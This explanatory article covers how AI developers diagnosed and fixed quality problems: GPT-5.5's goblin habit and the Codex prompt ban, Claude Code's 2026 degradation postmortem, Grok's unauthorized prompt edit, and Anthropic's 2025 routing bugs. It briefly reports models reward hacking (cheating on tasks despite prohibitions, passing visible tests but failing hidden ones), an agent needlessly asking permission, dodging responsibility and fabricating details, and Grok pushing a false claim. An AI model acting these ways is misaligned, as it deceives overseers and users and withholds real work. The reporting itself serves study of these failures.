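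This work came too late for GPT-5.5. When employees began testing the model in Codex, they immediately noticed how often it mentioned goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction to the developer prompt. Willison (2026) quotes the line, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures". It makes an exception for creatures that are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. The six named creatures are the ones OpenAI listed from its investigation. The line appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026).

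Goblins are close to an ideal target for a prompt instruction, because OpenAI could name the unwanted words and a model rarely needs them to fix software. The 2025 instruction against flattery had no such list of words. But the goblin instruction addresses only one symptom, and a model that follows it perfectly can still be overfamiliar and overuse metaphors, the behavior users had complained about in November. A broader instruction would also be risky, since a prompt edit can itself cause problems, as one did in Claude Code that same spring.

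### An instruction that users could delete

OpenAI published a short command for users who wanted the goblins back. Codex stores its instructions for each model in a file on the user's computer. The command takes the instructions for GPT-5.5, deletes every line that contains "goblins", saves the rest in a temporary file and starts Codex with that file. This removes both copies of the ban without changing the weights or the other instructions.

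The offer makes sense only if GPT-5.5 still had the habit. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, had already inferred this from the instruction alone. In a post quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), he reasoned that companies keep system prompts as short as they can, so the model would presumably mention goblins a lot without the instruction.

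The command also lets someone give Codex the same few hundred tasks with and without the line and count how often it mentions creatures. Only the line would differ, so a large enough gap would show the instruction's effect. OpenAI published no counts of its own, so it is unknown how much of the habit the line suppressed.

Some evidence comes from places where the instruction was absent. LM Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models, posted a plot of how often successive GPT models used "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words. Its traffic carried no instruction against creatures, so it could watch GPT-5.5 "run free", a phrase quoted in the LessWrong forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*. Barron Roth, a Google employee, searched his chat logs with agents that ran GPT-5.5 in a separate program called OpenClaw. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that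 at least one agent had used "goblin" several times in a day, roughly where a person might say "thingy". Nick Pash, who works on Codex at OpenAI, replied to Roth that this was "indeed one of the reasons" for the instruction.

However, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports about an hour of failed attempts to get GPT models to say "goblin" in one-message chats, both with the Codex prompt and with no system prompt. This is weaker evidence against the habit than it seems. If the word appeared in 1% of such replies, fifty attempts would still produce no goblins about 60% of the time ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$). The habit may also show up less in one-message chats, since Roth's examples came from agents he had been using at length.

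On May 5, 2026, six days after OpenAI published its explanation, a writer at TidBITS reported that goblins had also suddenly started appearing in a long ChatGPT conversation while he was preparing a presentation. They included "the spreadsheet goblin" and a file-format goblin "wearing a necktie". ChatGPT later referred to "the same file-format goblin we ran into with Keynote". Its earlier metaphor was in the conversation history, which made another goblin more likely. He added "And don't mention goblins!" to his custom instructions. OpenAI's account describes an instruction against goblins only for Codex, so he may have been using GPT-5.5 without one.

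### Why an earlier model was a poor option

OpenAI has not said whether it considered replacing GPT-5.5 with an earlier model. The case for doing so was much weaker than with GPT-4o, because GPT-4o's flattery had become sharply worse in a single update, while the goblin habit had built up over several models. GPT-5.4 used the word "goblin" less than GPT-5.5 did, but it had prompted complaints in March. To undo the first measured increase, OpenAI would have had to return to the models it offered before GPT-5.1, and it believes the habit may have started even earlier.

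Users would also have lost a lot if OpenAI had rolled back GPT-5.5. *OpenAI’s latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model put OpenAI back in first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many standard tests, but missed the top five in most of LM Arena's rankings, where people compare answers side by side and Claude Opus models led. People who used ChatGPT mainly for conversation might therefore have lost less than the index suggests, but programmers using Codex would have given up a stronger model just to stop it using one word.

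OpenAI has not mentioned a goblin-free version of GPT-5.5 that it could have restored. It could have retrained the model on filtered data, but it would have had to repeat expensive work and test the result from scratch. Adding a line to the prompt was the sensible choice for a harmless tic. But the same loop could also spread dangerous behavior, which might justify retraining.

### How far a prompt can counter training

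In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a trained behavior a system prompt can reverse, which OpenAI did not do, although they studied a different behavior in a much smaller model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, using training examples that had no system prompt, and its acceptance rate rose from 0% to 100%. When they added a system prompt telling the fine-tuned model to refuse such requests, the rate fell to 26.2%. The prompt therefore reversed 73.8% of the change, while going back to the original weights would have reversed all of it. A prompt had a similar effect in the other direction, as the original model accepted 76.1% of harmful requests when told to accept them.

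These figures may not hold for GPT-5.5, because a larger model may follow instructions better and a habit that training has pushed to 100% is probably harder to suppress than an occasional word. But with GPT-5.5, too, an explicit, relevant instruction can leave a sizable part of a behavior in place. Zhao and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which a model learned during reinforcement learning to cheat on its tasks and kept cheating under prompts that explicitly prohibited it.

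Their main experiment concerns the puzzle that OpenAI met with Nerdy, a habit trained under one prompt that appears under others. They trained two small models on four behaviors, each under 15 different system prompts, which made 120 fine-tuned models. One of the behaviors was using the word "Goblin". They then tested every model under the other prompts and calculated how narrow its habit was:

$$\text{narrowness} = \text{rate under the training prompt} - \text{average rate under other prompts}$$

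A narrowness of 100 points means the behavior always appears under the training prompt and never elsewhere. If a model has learned the habit well, a score near zero means the habit has spread everywhere.

How far a habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread broadly, while some other prompts kept them mostly contained. Zhao and colleagues could partly predict this before training by comparing the model's internal activity under each prompt with its activity under no special prompt. The more the two differed, the less the habit later spread. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 would be a perfect match. Their explanation is that a model has a default persona that influences its replies under every prompt, and that training under a prompt that resembles the default changes this persona.

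If they are right, rewarding a quirk under the Nerdy prompt was risky. The prompt's wise and enthusiastic mentor is still recognizably a helpful assistant, so the prompt may have been close to ChatGPT's default. Nobody has published a measurement of how close the two are in OpenAI's models.

The order of training also mattered. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to say "Goblin" with no system prompt and then trained the same habit under other prompts, average narrowness fell from 63.5 points to 4.8, meaning the habit appeared under almost any prompt. Something similar could happen in OpenAI's loop if creature-filled examples enter general fine-tuning and a later round rewards the same words under a particular personality. Each round would then make the habit harder to confine to one prompt.

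To find out why, Zhao and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's internal activity with the original model's, one layer at a time, either at the system prompt or at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. For narrow goblin habits, the replacement at the system prompt removed much of the behavior. For the habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant", the replacement at the assistant's marker worked instead. This may be why a new system prompt often fails to remove a habit that has spread, since the habit depends heavily on the marker, which is the same in every conversation.

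They also tested a way to contain a habit during training by penalizing the model when its responses drift from those of a reference persona. In reinforcement learning on coding tasks, the penalty cut the rate of solutions that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones from 42–55% to at most 0.2%, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. In principle, OpenAI could use such a penalty to train a quirky personality without changing the model's other personalities. Like the data filter, though, the penalty has to be in place before the habit forms.

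### Whether the instruction wears off

A model may have to follow an instruction at the top of a Codex session through hours of work. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar situation in simulated conversations, using constraints taken from real ones. Even when models had only one constraint to follow, their accuracy fell steadily as the conversation grew longer, with drops of more than 11%. This may also apply to the ban on goblins, which is a single simple rule, although the constraints in *SEQUOR* came from users and models may treat a developer's instructions differently.

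Other work suggests the decline levels off. *Drift No More?* (2025) told models to write exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone, in 100 to 200 words. Later turns pushed against those rules, asking first for a slightly more conversational style, then for a personal anecdote, then for more of the same. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) reports that the models drifted from their instructions but settled at a stable distance instead of getting steadily worse. In its own tests, it found that adherence stopped changing after the second turn when users applied pressure.

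Its title refers to a more awkward finding, that models can repeat their constraints correctly when asked and still break them. OpenAI included the goblin line twice, which should help if the model loses track of a rule in a long prompt but will probably add little if the model can recite the rule while breaking it.

System prompts also don't help every model equally. *One Battle After Another* (2025) ran 50 long instruction-following conversations with and without a system prompt that set out the task. Gemini 3 Pro lost the most when the prompt was missing, and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost about 3 points on a robustness score. Llama 4 did about 2 points better without it. A difference that small on 50 samples could easily be chance, but developers should still retest a corrective line whenever they change models.

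### Later OpenAI models

Sam Altman joked that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins", Mother Jones reported. OpenAI does not appear to have published a count of creature words for GPT-5.6 or any later model, so there is no public test of whether removing the reward and filtering the data reduced their use.

The indirect evidence is mildly encouraging. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns developers that GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, "may use recurring phrases across sessions". It offers a prompt against stock wording that lists phrases such as "delve", "leverage" and "Bottom Line:", but no creatures. If goblins were still a frequent complaint, they would probably be on that list. The guide also describes Astra as better at following instructions than earlier models, so a ban on goblins may work better on it than on GPT-5.5, though the guide gives no figures for this.

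Verbal habits in general have not gone away. In *GPT-5.6 dialogue behavior*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that characters in GPT-5.6's fiction constantly correct or dispute the exact wording of the previous line, even when the prompt explicitly tells the model not to. This is one person's observation, and the habit is harder to count than mentions of goblins. It is also harder to ban, because no list of words describes it. When OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, its newest models were GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The card deals mainly with biological, cyber and self-improvement risks, so a count of verbal tics would have to come from another source.

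## Claude Code, spring 2026: undoing faults that were never in the weights

The goblin instruction held down a habit that stayed in GPT-5.5's weights. That same spring Anthropic had the reverse problem with Claude Code, its coding agent: the weights were sound, but changes to the software around them made the product worse. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem from April 23, 2026, the company traced weeks of complaints to three changes:

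| Change | Start | End | Days | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | 34 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | 15 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | 4 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The length limit changed the system prompt, $s$, and the bug changed the conversation history, $h$. Reasoning effort is a setting that Claude Code sends with each request. Undoing any of these changes gives the same weights the same input and settings as before, so the reversal share for future replies is 100%, which prompting against a trained habit can't guarantee.

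### The lowered default

When Anthropic brought Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February, it set the default reasoning effort to high. The model sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen, and it used a lot of tokens. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks at medium effort, so the company made medium the default and told users about the change in a dialog box.

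Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices at startup and a more visible effort selector, but most people stayed on medium effort. On April 7, Anthropic restored the old default, calling the change "the wrong tradeoff".

Users who knew about the setting could have applied the same remedy weeks earlier by typing "/effort high". Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, explained the change on the forum Hacker News under the username bcherny. One user replied that he had not noticed the new default until the quality of the output "nosedived", and that fixing the problems had taken him perhaps a day of work.

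The reversal also brought back the long waits and extra token use. It may not have reached everyone at once. According to VentureBeat, the April 7 release notes list business and API customers, but not individual subscribers. Anthropic's postmortem gives the same date and mentions no exceptions.

### How the bug discarded Claude's reasoning

Claude Code sends the whole conversation with every request, including the reasoning behind Claude's earlier edits. Reprocessing all of it each time would be slow and expensive, so Anthropic keeps a processed copy in a cache. Cherny told the user 6keZbCECT2uB that normally every message except the latest comes from the cache. After an hour without activity, none of them do. A user who returned to a conversation of 900,000 tokens would use up a large part of their allowance with one message.

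Anthropic wanted to make returning cheaper by leaving out old reasoning. Since the system had to process the conversation again anyway, a shorter one would save time and tokens. The plan went wrong as follows:

1. A user works with Claude for ten turns, then leaves for more than an hour.
2. On the eleventh turn, Claude Code tells the API to drop the reasoning from earlier turns. Anthropic intended this.
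3. On the twelfth turn, Claude Code should go back to sending the reasoning history. Instead it repeats the order to drop it, so the reasoning from the eleventh turn disappears too.
4. The same thing happens on every later turn until the user closes the program.

Claude could still see which files it had edited and which commands it had run, but not why. It repeated itself, seemed forgetful and chose odd tools.

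Claude could also lose reasoning in the middle of a task. Anthropic's *Context editing* explains that a message containing only tool results continues the current turn, while any other user message starts a new one. If a user typed a follow-up while Claude was halfway through a series of commands, that message started a new turn, and Claude lost the reasoning it had just been working from.

Dropping reasoning to save tokens also changed the cached text, so the system had to process part of the conversation again and ended up using more tokens. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their limits sooner than expected.

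Anthropic called idle sessions a "corner case". Willison (2026) wrote that he had 11 of them open and probably spent more time in them than in new sessions. People who gave Claude a long job and went to do something else would have hit the bug regularly.

### What the fix could restore

The missing reasoning may have survived. Anthropic says that the API removes it only after a request arrives, while the program on the user's side keeps the full history. A repaired Claude Code could therefore have sent the old reasoning again when a user continued an affected session. Anthropic has not said whether this happened. However, Cherny said that when a setting hides reasoning from the interface, the transcripts on the user's computer do not contain the raw text. In those cases, recovery may have depended on what Anthropic had kept.

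The fix came in version 2.1.101 of Claude Code, so it presumably didn't affect sessions still running on an older version. Someone who left a session open for days could still have had the bug after April 10 without knowing it.

An affected session still contained the replies Claude had written without its old reasoning, even with all of that reasoning restored. To remove them, a user had to start a new session and explain the task again.

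None of the three remedies could change code already saved to a project. A developer could use the dates in the postmortem to find edits worth checking, but the dates don't identify the sessions that had gone idle. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026), Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, warned that inexperienced developers would not catch the flaws and would put "serious defects" into working products. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* noted that a person notices a drop in quality and adjusts, whereas an automated pipeline may carry the error through three more tasks before anyone sees it.

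Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits on April 23, which returned some of the allowance the bug had wasted, but not the time spent on repairs.

### Testing the prompt line by line

Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, which Anthropic says makes it smarter on hard problems but uses more tokens. To shorten its output, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic found no regression in several weeks of internal testing and released the line with Opus 4.7 on April 16.

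Anthropic found the fault while it was investigating the earlier complaints. Its engineers removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, a method known as ablation. If $q(s)$ is the model's score on an evaluation with the full prompt and $q(s_{-i})$ its score without line $i$, then the effect of that line is

$$e_i = q(s) - q(s_{-i})$$

A negative $e_i$ means the line does harm. Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations than it had before the launch, and one of them showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic reverted the prompt in the April 20 release.

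How could weeks of testing miss this? Anthropic's explanation is that the first set of evaluations was too narrow. Size may also have mattered, since a small drop is hard to see in noisy results. Suppose that Claude solves 70% of the tasks in a test, and that engineers run 500 tasks with each version of the prompt. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.029$$

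or 2.9 percentage points, so chance alone will often produce a gap of 3 points. To make such a gap twice the standard error, they would need about 1,900 tasks per version. (Anthropic has not published the size of its tests, and comparing the two prompts on identical tasks would reduce the number somewhat.)

The same arithmetic is a reason for some caution about the 3% drop, because anyone who tests many lines on many evaluations will find a few drops by chance. Chance is less likely here because both models got worse. Anthropic also risked little by removing the line, since the worst outcome was longer replies.

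Removing one line at a time can miss faults that involve several lines. Codex's ban on goblins appears twice in its prompt, so deleting one copy might change nothing, and an engineer could wrongly conclude that the ban has no effect. Anthropic said the length limit hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", which it did not list. Testing every combination is impractical, since a prompt with 20 removable lines has over a million possible versions.

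InfoQ reports a Reddit user's claim that the reversal was incomplete. The user said that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt afterwards, and wrote a script to counter them. InfoQ reads too much into this when it treats the report as independent confirmation and the script's success as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. The phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", are not the 25-word limit, and a reminder to check one's work could improve the output whether or not that limit remained.

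Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and to continue the ablations. It will also limit changes meant for one model to that model, which would have helped in April, when a line written for Opus 4.7 also went to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. For changes that might make the model less intelligent, it plans gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it reaches more people.

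### Why older weights would not have helped

A weight rollback would not have fixed these faults, because Claude Code would have sent the older weights the same medium effort setting, the same history with the reasoning missing and, in April, the same length limit. The evaluation results support this for the length limit, since Opus 4.6 also lost 3%. Users who switched from Opus 4.7 back to Opus 4.6 within Claude Code between April 16 and 20 still had the faulty prompt.

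The same reasoning explains why Anthropic says the API was unaffected. Claude Code is a program that builds requests and sends them to the API. Developers who build their own requests choose the effort level, write the system prompt and decide how much history to include, so the faulty defaults never reached them. The faults did affect developers who used the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, because the toolkit does part of this work for them. They also affected users of Claude Cowork, an agent for work other than programming.

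Someone who ran Claude Code with an API key therefore still had the lowered default. Pinning a model snapshot would not have helped, since the snapshot had not changed. Staying on an older version of Claude Code might have helped, but Anthropic can also change some of the program's behavior remotely. Cherny told users that turning off telemetry (automatic reports to Anthropic about how the program is running) also switches off the controls for its experiments.

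### Why the diagnosis took so long

Anthropic began investigating in early March and published its explanation about seven weeks after the first change. At first it could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. A hypothetical example shows why. If 10% of sessions normally go badly, and a bug raises that to 30% for users who account for a tenth of all sessions, the overall rate rises only to 12%.

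The overlap between faults made their causes harder to identify. The lower effort setting and the bug were both active from March 26 to April 7. After Anthropic restored the setting, Claude remained forgetful in old sessions for three more days, so a user with one open could reasonably have concluded that effort had never been the problem. The length limit then arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so users could not tell whether worse results came from the prompt or the model.

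A change to usage limits added to the confusion. On March 26, the day the bug went out, an Anthropic employee announced that subscribers would use up their five-hour limits faster at peak times, and estimated that about 7% of users would hit limits they had not hit before. Some of the complaints about limits probably came from this policy and some from the bug, and users could hardly tell which from their own records.

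Anthropic's staff also had trouble seeing the bug, partly because many were using a different build of Claude Code from the public one. An internal experiment with message queuing made the bug harder to reproduce, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests. Once engineers started looking for the cause, they took more than a week to confirm it. Anthropic later gave the same code to its automated reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

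LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) describes this period as seven weeks of silent degradation. The effort change was not silent, since Anthropic had announced it in the product and in its release notes. But users had no way to learn about the bug, and Anthropic's early replies pointed them to their settings. According to Nolan, many felt the company was blaming them for its own fault.

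### What users measured

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in chipmaker AMD's AI group. On April 2 she published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude was reasoning less, stopping early more often, and editing code before it had read enough of it. Her team also counted how often Claude gave up, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. According to TechRadar, that count rose from zero to about ten a day after early March.

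Cherny disputed her estimate of how much Claude was thinking. Claude Code had hidden the model's reasoning from the interface since February, and he said that its absence from the saved transcripts had probably distorted the estimate. His objection to the estimate is a good one, but it does not apply to the counts of what Claude did. The jump after early March also fits the March 4 change well.

The three changes explain the start of the decline less well, because Laurenzo estimated that reasoning had already fallen by about 67% by late February, before any of them was made. InfoQ is right that the symptoms she reported align closely with the causes Anthropic identified, but the dates do not.

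One possible cause of the earlier decline is adaptive thinking, a mode in which the model decides how long to reason. Cherny said that it became the default on February 9. He later examined five transcripts from a user who had kept effort set to high. He wrote that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, such as a version number and a list of software packages, and that the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off while Anthropic investigated. One user said that this made a huge difference, but the user who had supplied the transcripts still got poor results. Five transcripts are weak evidence, and the postmortem does not mention adaptive thinking. If it was at fault, the cause may lie partly in the trained model, since the model chooses when to think.

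Other figures were weaker evidence of a decline. On April 12 the operators of the BridgeBench test announced that Opus 4.6's accuracy had dropped by 15 percentage points. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the first run had used six tasks and the second 30, and that accuracy on the six shared tasks had dropped by only about two points. Kennedy's team reported a 47% fall in code quality, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. Nolan also cites the security firm Veracode, which found vulnerabilities in 52% of the tasks it gave Opus 4.7, but the rate for the older Opus 4.1 was 51%, so this is little evidence of a sudden decline.

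Kennedy's 47% and Anthropic's 3% are compatible, because Anthropic's number covers one line of the prompt on one evaluation. The company has published no figure for the bug, which probably did more damage in the sessions it reached, so nobody outside Anthropic can say how much of the decline the three faults explain. The period from April 10 to 16 would be a good test, because none of the faults should have been active. If sessions on the updated program during that week were still worse than in January, something else was wrong.

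### Grok's system prompt, May 2025

A prompt edit can also do harm within hours. For several hours on May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, Neowin reported. The change, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, violated xAI's policies and "core values", the company said in a statement quoted by IT-Online. It did not name the person responsible.

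If xAI's account is right, removing the edit fully fixed the problem in new conversations because Grok, unlike GPT-4o, had no trained habit that the restored prompt needed to suppress.

Restoring the prompt did not retract the public replies Grok had already posted. Someone would have had to delete them one at a time, and screenshots and quotations would have survived. If a user answered one of these posts, Grok may also have received its own false claim again as part of the conversation.

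The edit may not explain everything Grok got wrong that week. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not said whether the edit caused this too.

xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and the person who made this one had got around it. The company promised additional checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems miss, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Engadget adds that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

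xAI also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. With GPT-4o and Claude Code, users had no such record to consult when the behavior changed. But a published file shows only what the prompt is supposed to be. An employee who can bypass the review of a prompt might be able to change the live version without updating the public one.

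## Claude in 2025 and ChatGPT's safety routing: requests sent to a different server or model

In August 2025 a routing mistake at Anthropic made some of Claude's answers worse. A month later OpenAI began deliberately rerouting sensitive ChatGPT messages from the models users had picked to models it considered better suited to handle them.

### Claude requests on the wrong servers

On August 5, 2025, Anthropic's routing began sending some short requests to servers configured for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 it was preparing to offer, with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. Those requests got worse answers. Anthropic has not explained why the long-context configuration caused problems for short requests.

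At first the mistake affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 Anthropic made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over its servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted.

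Claude's routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a server had answered a request, follow-ups were likely to go to the same server. Providers often route this way because a server that has already processed a conversation can reuse that computation, though Anthropic did not give its own reason. Sticky routing does not change how many requests go wrong on average, but it concentrates the failures on fewer people.

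Suppose that 1,000 users each have one conversation of 50 messages, and that 0.8% of all messages, or 400, go to the wrong servers. If the router picks a server afresh for every message, the share of users who get at least one bad answer is

$$1 - (1 - 0.008)^{50} \approx 33\%$$

and most of them get only one. If every conversation stays on its first server, only 8 users are affected, but all 50 of their answers come from the wrong server. Claude's routing was somewhere between these extremes.

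A user could therefore see Claude fail for a whole afternoon while a colleague using the same model saw nothing unusual. A repeated request in the same conversation would probably have gone to the same server. A new conversation might have gone to a different one, but nobody outside Anthropic knew to try this.

### Two faults in choosing tokens

Two more faults appeared in late August, both on the Google chips (TPUs) that run part of Claude's service. The misconfiguration that produced stray Thai and Chinese characters, as well as obvious syntax errors in code, went live on August 25. Anthropic fixed it by rolling back the change, though not for every model at once. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an Anthropic status notice that dates the trouble with Opus 4.1 from 17:30 UTC on August 25 to 02:00 UTC on August 28 (56.5 hours). In the notice, Anthropic attributed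 the problem to an update to the serving software, which it had by then rolled back for that model. This was probably the same fault, since the models and dates match the corrupted output described in the postmortem. Sonnet 4 still had it until September 2.

The token-selection bug had a longer history. To find the most probable tokens quickly, Anthropic used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which may misjudge the least likely candidates but should never lose the best one. The bug came to light in stages:

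1. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its code occasionally dropped the most probable token when temperature, the setting for randomness, was zero. It added a workaround.
2. Engineers later traced this to a mismatch in arithmetic. The model computed probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) converted some operations to 32 bits. Two parts of the system could then disagree about which token was the most probable, and that token could vanish from the list.
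3. On August 26, 2025 Anthropic deployed new code that fixed the mismatch. It removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a separate compiler bug. Without it, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together).

The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the code on September 4. After users reported problems with Opus 3, it rolled back the code for that model on September 12. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the code there too as a precaution.

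These rollbacks presumably brought back the old workaround, which restored the quality of the answers but left the compiler bug in place. For a lasting repair, Anthropic switched to an exact search for the top tokens, which is slightly less efficient, and worked with the compiler's engineers on a fix. Anthropic warned that the corrected code may include slightly different tokens near the probability cutoff than the old code did, so a few customers might need to adjust their settings.

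### When the fixes reached each platform

Customers can use Claude directly from Anthropic or through two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock. The dates below come from the postmortem:

| Fault | Anthropic's own platform | Vertex AI | Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers (Sonnet 4) | First deployed September 4, complete by September 16 | Complete by September 16 | Complete by September 18 |
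| Corrupted output | Over by August 28 for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; September 2 for Sonnet 4 | Not affected | Not affected |
| Token selection | September 4 for Haiku 3.5; September 12 for Opus 3; no date for Sonnet 4 | Not affected | Not affected |

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of status updates, announced on September 9 that the routing fix had gone out and the incident was resolved, a week before the rollout finished on Anthropic's own platform. A user who still got misrouted answers that week would have read that the problem was over. The Bedrock date is a day after the postmortem was published on September 17, so it was either a forecast or added later. For the token-selection bug, the status page gives August 26 to September 5, while the postmortem gives both August 25 and August 26 for the deployment and September 4 for the first rollback. Time zones could explain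 these one-day differences.

Misrouting also varied by platform. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. A developer who compared Sonnet 4 on Vertex AI with Sonnet 4 from Anthropic on August 31 could have found a real difference, even though both used the same weights.

Anthropic told developers at the time that models with the same snapshot date were identical across platforms "and do not change", and that the date let them "rely on stable performance". The weights apparently did not change. But Opus 3, whose snapshot dates from February 29, 2024, gave worse answers in August 2025, even to customers who had pinned that snapshot to keep its behavior stable.

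### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic normally runs standard tests before a change goes live and tries the change on a small group of servers first. Those tests missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a single wrong token may produce an odd sentence but still leave the final answer correct. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read, which made users' reports harder to reproduce. When complaints jumped on August 29, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

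Some users suspected that Anthropic had deliberately cut quality to save computing power. Anthropic denied this, writing that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The evidence it published supports the denial reasonably well, since the corrupted characters and the compiler bug are unlikely results of an attempt to save money, but outsiders cannot check the routing records.

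Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service. This should especially help detect routing errors, which a test sent straight to a healthy server would miss. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, complained that the company relied too much on such evaluations and seemed to lack unit tests, small automatic checks of individual pieces of code. A unit test that compared the shortcut with an exact search might have caught the token-selection bug, provided that it used one of the affected batch sizes. It would not have caught the load-balancing error, which involved no wrong calculation.

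Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether running Claude on three kinds of hardware was worth the drawbacks for customers. The variety gives Anthropic more capacity, but the same weights can produce different text on each added platform.

### GPT-4o's removal and return

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a system that automatically switches between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. The switching failed on the first day. In a post reproduced by Willison (2025), Sam Altman wrote that it had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He also promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

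The bigger complaint was about GPT-4o. As each account received GPT-5, OpenAI removed GPT-4o and seven other models from it, with no notice period. Old conversations stayed, but a chat started with GPT-4o now opened in GPT-5, as Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, reported. For ChatGPT users, this amounted to rerouting every GPT-4o request. The API still offered the model. (API customers can have their requests redirected too, as happened with a Gemini endpoint that May.)

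Many users objected that GPT-5 was no substitute for GPT-4o. One wrote on Reddit that they relied on GPT-4o for creative work, roleplay and "emotional nuance", and that GPT-5 was different enough to disrupt how they worked. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison relays, pointed out the ethical problem. OpenAI had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency, which was a good reason to stop people from relying on it. But suddenly removing it would hurt the most dependent users most.

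Altman relented on August 8, a day after the launch, and said GPT-4o would return for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. (Platformer dates the announcement to Sunday, August 10, but Willison copied Altman's Reddit post within minutes on Friday, August 8.) By August 12, GPT-4o was back in the model menu for all paying users, who no longer had to turn on a setting for older models to see it, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. Free users did not get the model back. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

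### How ChatGPT reroutes sensitive messages

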